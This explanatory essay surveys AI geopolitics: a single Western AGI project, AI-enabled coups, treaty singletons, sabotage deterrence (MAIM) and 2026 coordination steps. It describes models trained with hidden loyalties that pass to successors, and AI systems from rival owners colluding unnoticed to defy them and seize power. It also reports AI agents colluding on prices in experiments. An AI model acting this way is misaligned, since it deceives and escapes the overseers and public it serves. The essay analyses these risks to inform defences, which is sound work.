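A government that wanted to pool its country's chips or protect its AI secrets could merge the leading companies into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, argues that this would concentrate power. No rival company would have both the expertise and the motive to expose the project's misconduct. Competing companies have to sell what they make to survive, but a single project would not face that pressure to sell its best AI to outsiders. A president could also get much more involved in one project than in several. The government could order the project to sell access or stay out of politics, but a later government could cancel those orders.

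A merger of American companies would leave one pole in the United States, but not necessarily in the world. The merged project could use much of the 72% of AI compute that is now in the country. Forethought thinks China might respond by speeding up, merging its own projects and trying harder to steal model weights, or even by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project. So the result might be two national projects instead of several companies. The world would become unipolar only if one of them then got far ahead, for instance through a software feedback loop. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that, in that case, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

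Governments can get most of what they want without merging AI projects. Defence contracts and security rules can protect secrets at several companies. Rising training costs push out smaller companies, but a market can support two projects if total revenue is more than twice what one of them costs. To stop the leader from pulling away, a government could make the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Buyers would be a year behind if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a month behind if it grows tenfold a month. The rule would therefore limit the ratio between the leader's capabilities and its rivals' however fast AI improved.

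Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would do more harm than good, but says the question is very unclear. American policy has so far left the companies separate. A congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, but President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026 that relies on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

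### A coup inside the leading state

Dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse an order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence by letting a head of state fill the army and the civil service with AI systems that obey nobody else. This could happen without an obvious plot. In one scenario, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. The manufacturers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first.

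The chief executive of an AI company could secretly replace researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to give the next model a hidden loyalty to the executive. Each model would pass this loyalty on to its successor, and eventually the armed forces would buy one. A group with sole use of the best AI might instead hack into military robots or secretly build its own. It would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening.

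Such a coup would remove the checks inside one state but leave the number of states unchanged. To make the world unipolar, the plotters would have to seize a country that could already dominate the others or soon would. Forethought thinks very fast AI progress could put the leading country in that position.

All this requires AI far beyond today's, so governments still have time to prepare. Forethought recommends audits for hidden loyalties, rules that forbid AI systems to help with coups, and buying military AI from several independent suppliers. If each supplier has a 5% chance of selling secretly loyal systems, relying on one supplier means a 5% chance that the whole robot army has a hidden loyalty. With five suppliers of equal size, the chance that most of the army does falls to about 0.1%, but the chance that at least one part does rises to 23%. A few battalions can be enough for a coup,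 so the parts of the army without hidden loyalties would have to be ready to fight them.

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to power. The safeguards might still help, partly because leaders may not consider seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity.

### A singleton by treaty

States could also end their rivalry voluntarily, with a treaty strong enough to create a singleton. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes two ways this could happen. In one, the nuclear powers put all frontier AI development in a single complex of data centres, inspect it together and build a superintelligence that serves all their governments. In the other, they hold one another back by threatening sabotage until they can sign a treaty that AI systems enforce. The paper classes both outcomes as multipolar because no country gains a decisive advantage. But the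 first would be a singleton if the joint superintelligence could overrule every government it served.

Whether states would agree to restrain themselves depends on what they expect of one another. Suppose each of two states gains 1 unit by racing, whatever the other does. Let *D* be the expected damage from an AI disaster, which both suffer if either of them races. A state that holds back prevents this damage only if its rival does the same, which has probability *p*. Holding back is then the better choice if

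*p* × *D* > 1.

With *D* at 10, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that its rival will too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, because the downsides of a race can outweigh the benefits of winning it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is much more pessimistic, because in its model a state that waits does nothing to make disaster less likely. That amounts to setting *p* at zero, so states race however bad the disaster would be.

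Each side of a treaty therefore needs good evidence that the other is complying. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that programs able to read each other's code could provide it. This would be hard with today's AI, because a model's behaviour depends on billions of weights that nobody fully understands. A state could also show inspectors one system and run another. Checking what a data centre is doing might be easier. In principle, an AI inspector could examine the records inside it and report only whether the owner was breaking the treaty, so neither side would have to reveal its secrets. But both sides would have to trust the inspector.

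Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, think traditional arms control is badly suited to AI. Military and civilian systems often work in the same way, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" instead, in which leading states and companies make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for instance by running them on distinct hardware. States would have to commit to much less than under a full treaty, but the cartel would not create a singleton.

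### Could AI systems combine across their owners?

AI systems that belong to rival companies or states could become one pole by making a deal. They would need aims that their owners don't share, a way to communicate unnoticed, and enough control over weapons, networks or factories to defy those owners. They would also need a reason to trust one another. If they could verify each other's commitments, they might divide the gains according to their bargaining power and then act like a single agent. People would have little say in the bargain if they had little left to offer or to threaten with.

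This would be easier if several states ran copies of one company's model, because copies on opposite sides might have the same aims from the start and hardly need to negotiate. If the model were secretly loyal to one person, the effect would be much the same, except that this person would become the only pole.

A plan to seize power is harder to keep secret when the AI systems involved are different from one another. If 20 systems have to join and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting the plan to its owner, the chance that it stays secret is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If all 20 are copies that make the same choice, the chance is 90%. Using AI from several developers therefore offers some protection, though their systems may not be fully independent. There is little evidence so far. AI agents have colluded on prices in experiments, but that is very different from seizing power together.

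### Sabotage as a deterrent

Nuclear weapons may keep some states independent whatever happens in AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a further restraint, in which rivals sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the others through AI before it succeeds. Because every state expects this, none has much reason to try. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A single national project would be an obvious target for the attacks, which would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres and finally to wider hostilities.

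According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a balance is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and can sabotage it. Critics doubt that either condition would hold, or that states could agree on what should trigger an attack.

Hendrycks has suggested acting against a rival once it has thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this leaves very little margin for error, and that a state could reach that point in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. A better coding model, for example, also speeds up AI research, and even its developers can't predict by how much. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because states would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

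Rivals can't easily track each other's AI progress by spying. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres, which are fairly easy to watch, may be a poor guide to progress. Senior American policymakers said DeepSeek's R1 had surprised them, and DeepSeek credited better algorithms for much of its success. If a state misses a rival's breakthrough, the rival could come to dominate it, and a false alarm could start a war.

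False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough, and that intelligence agencies would notice it 90% of the time but would also raise the alarm in 5% of the other years. Only about 27% of their alarms would then be real.

Sabotage may also do too little damage. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI adds that in war games about AI, American and Chinese sabotage has slowed both sides without stopping either. This objection is stronger against a plan to prevent superintelligence than against a plan to preserve the balance of power. If a leader is four months ahead and sabotage delays it by four months, its rival catches up. But the rival would have to repeat the attack whenever the leader pulled ahead,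 and the leader could strike back at the rival's project.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections give automated research months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that vague limits can deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit by taking down the power grid. They think false alarms come from the race itself, and that frightened states would be tempted to attack with or without MAIM. These arguments are persuasive, but they show only that agreed steps of escalation would be better than none, not that the balance would hold.

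The balance could also become more dangerous with time. *Against racing to AGI* notes that if AI projects became well protected against spies and hackers, the only threat left would be missile strikes. MIRI would rather limit things that are easier to monitor, such as advanced chipmaking and large concentrations of compute. Those limits would stop AI development much earlier, so states that want its benefits would find them harder to accept. A leader could also give its rivals less reason to attack. Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, lists openness and technology-sharing agreements among the ways to do this.

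### Coordination in late 2026

Companies and governments took small steps towards coordination in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to do the same. Altman also agreed that companies need to pace their progress, but the commitments covered only the evaluators.

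On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. The channel could make false alarms less dangerous, but as announced, neither it nor the dialogue limits what either country can build.

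### What each side fears

Opponents of a unipolar outcome fear tyranny and mistakes that nobody can correct. A ruler whose AI systems do all the work and all the fighting doesn't need to keep anyone content, even allies, and Forethought thinks such a ruler could stay in power indefinitely. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a contest for total power favours ruthless people, so they may take over a project that began with good intentions. Even well-meaning rulers might build mistaken values into the systems that run everything, or overlook a flaw that a competitor's engineers would have found.

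People who prefer a single power mostly worry about the harm rivals do to one another and to everybody else. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Brundage argues that AI companies already cut corners on safety to keep up with one another, and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable. An actor without rivals could stop for a year to check its systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

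Dangerous capabilities could also spread far beyond the leading powers. Fearon worries less about war between great powers than about AI that helps individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. If 100 actors had such a capability and each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 10% a year, compared with 0.1% if only one equally careful actor had it.

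Defenders of a multipolar outcome can answer that trying to become the single power is itself dangerous, because rivals may attack first and a rushed project may lose control of its AI. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* estimates a two-thirds chance that the leading project will aim for a unipolar outcome. It gives such an attempt a one in four chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with three in four for an attempt at a multipolar outcome. Overall, that makes a successful unipolar outcome 17% likely, a successful multipolar one 25% likely, and catastrophe 58% likely. These are one writer's guesses, and someone who thought racing less dangerous could easily conclude that a successful unipolar outcome is more likely than a successful multipolar one.

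The number of powers may also matter less than the limits on each of them. Forethought thinks the choice between one project and several matters much less than whether either arrangement is done well or badly. For instance, a single project that had to share its models with competing companies might be safer than several companies under careless rules.
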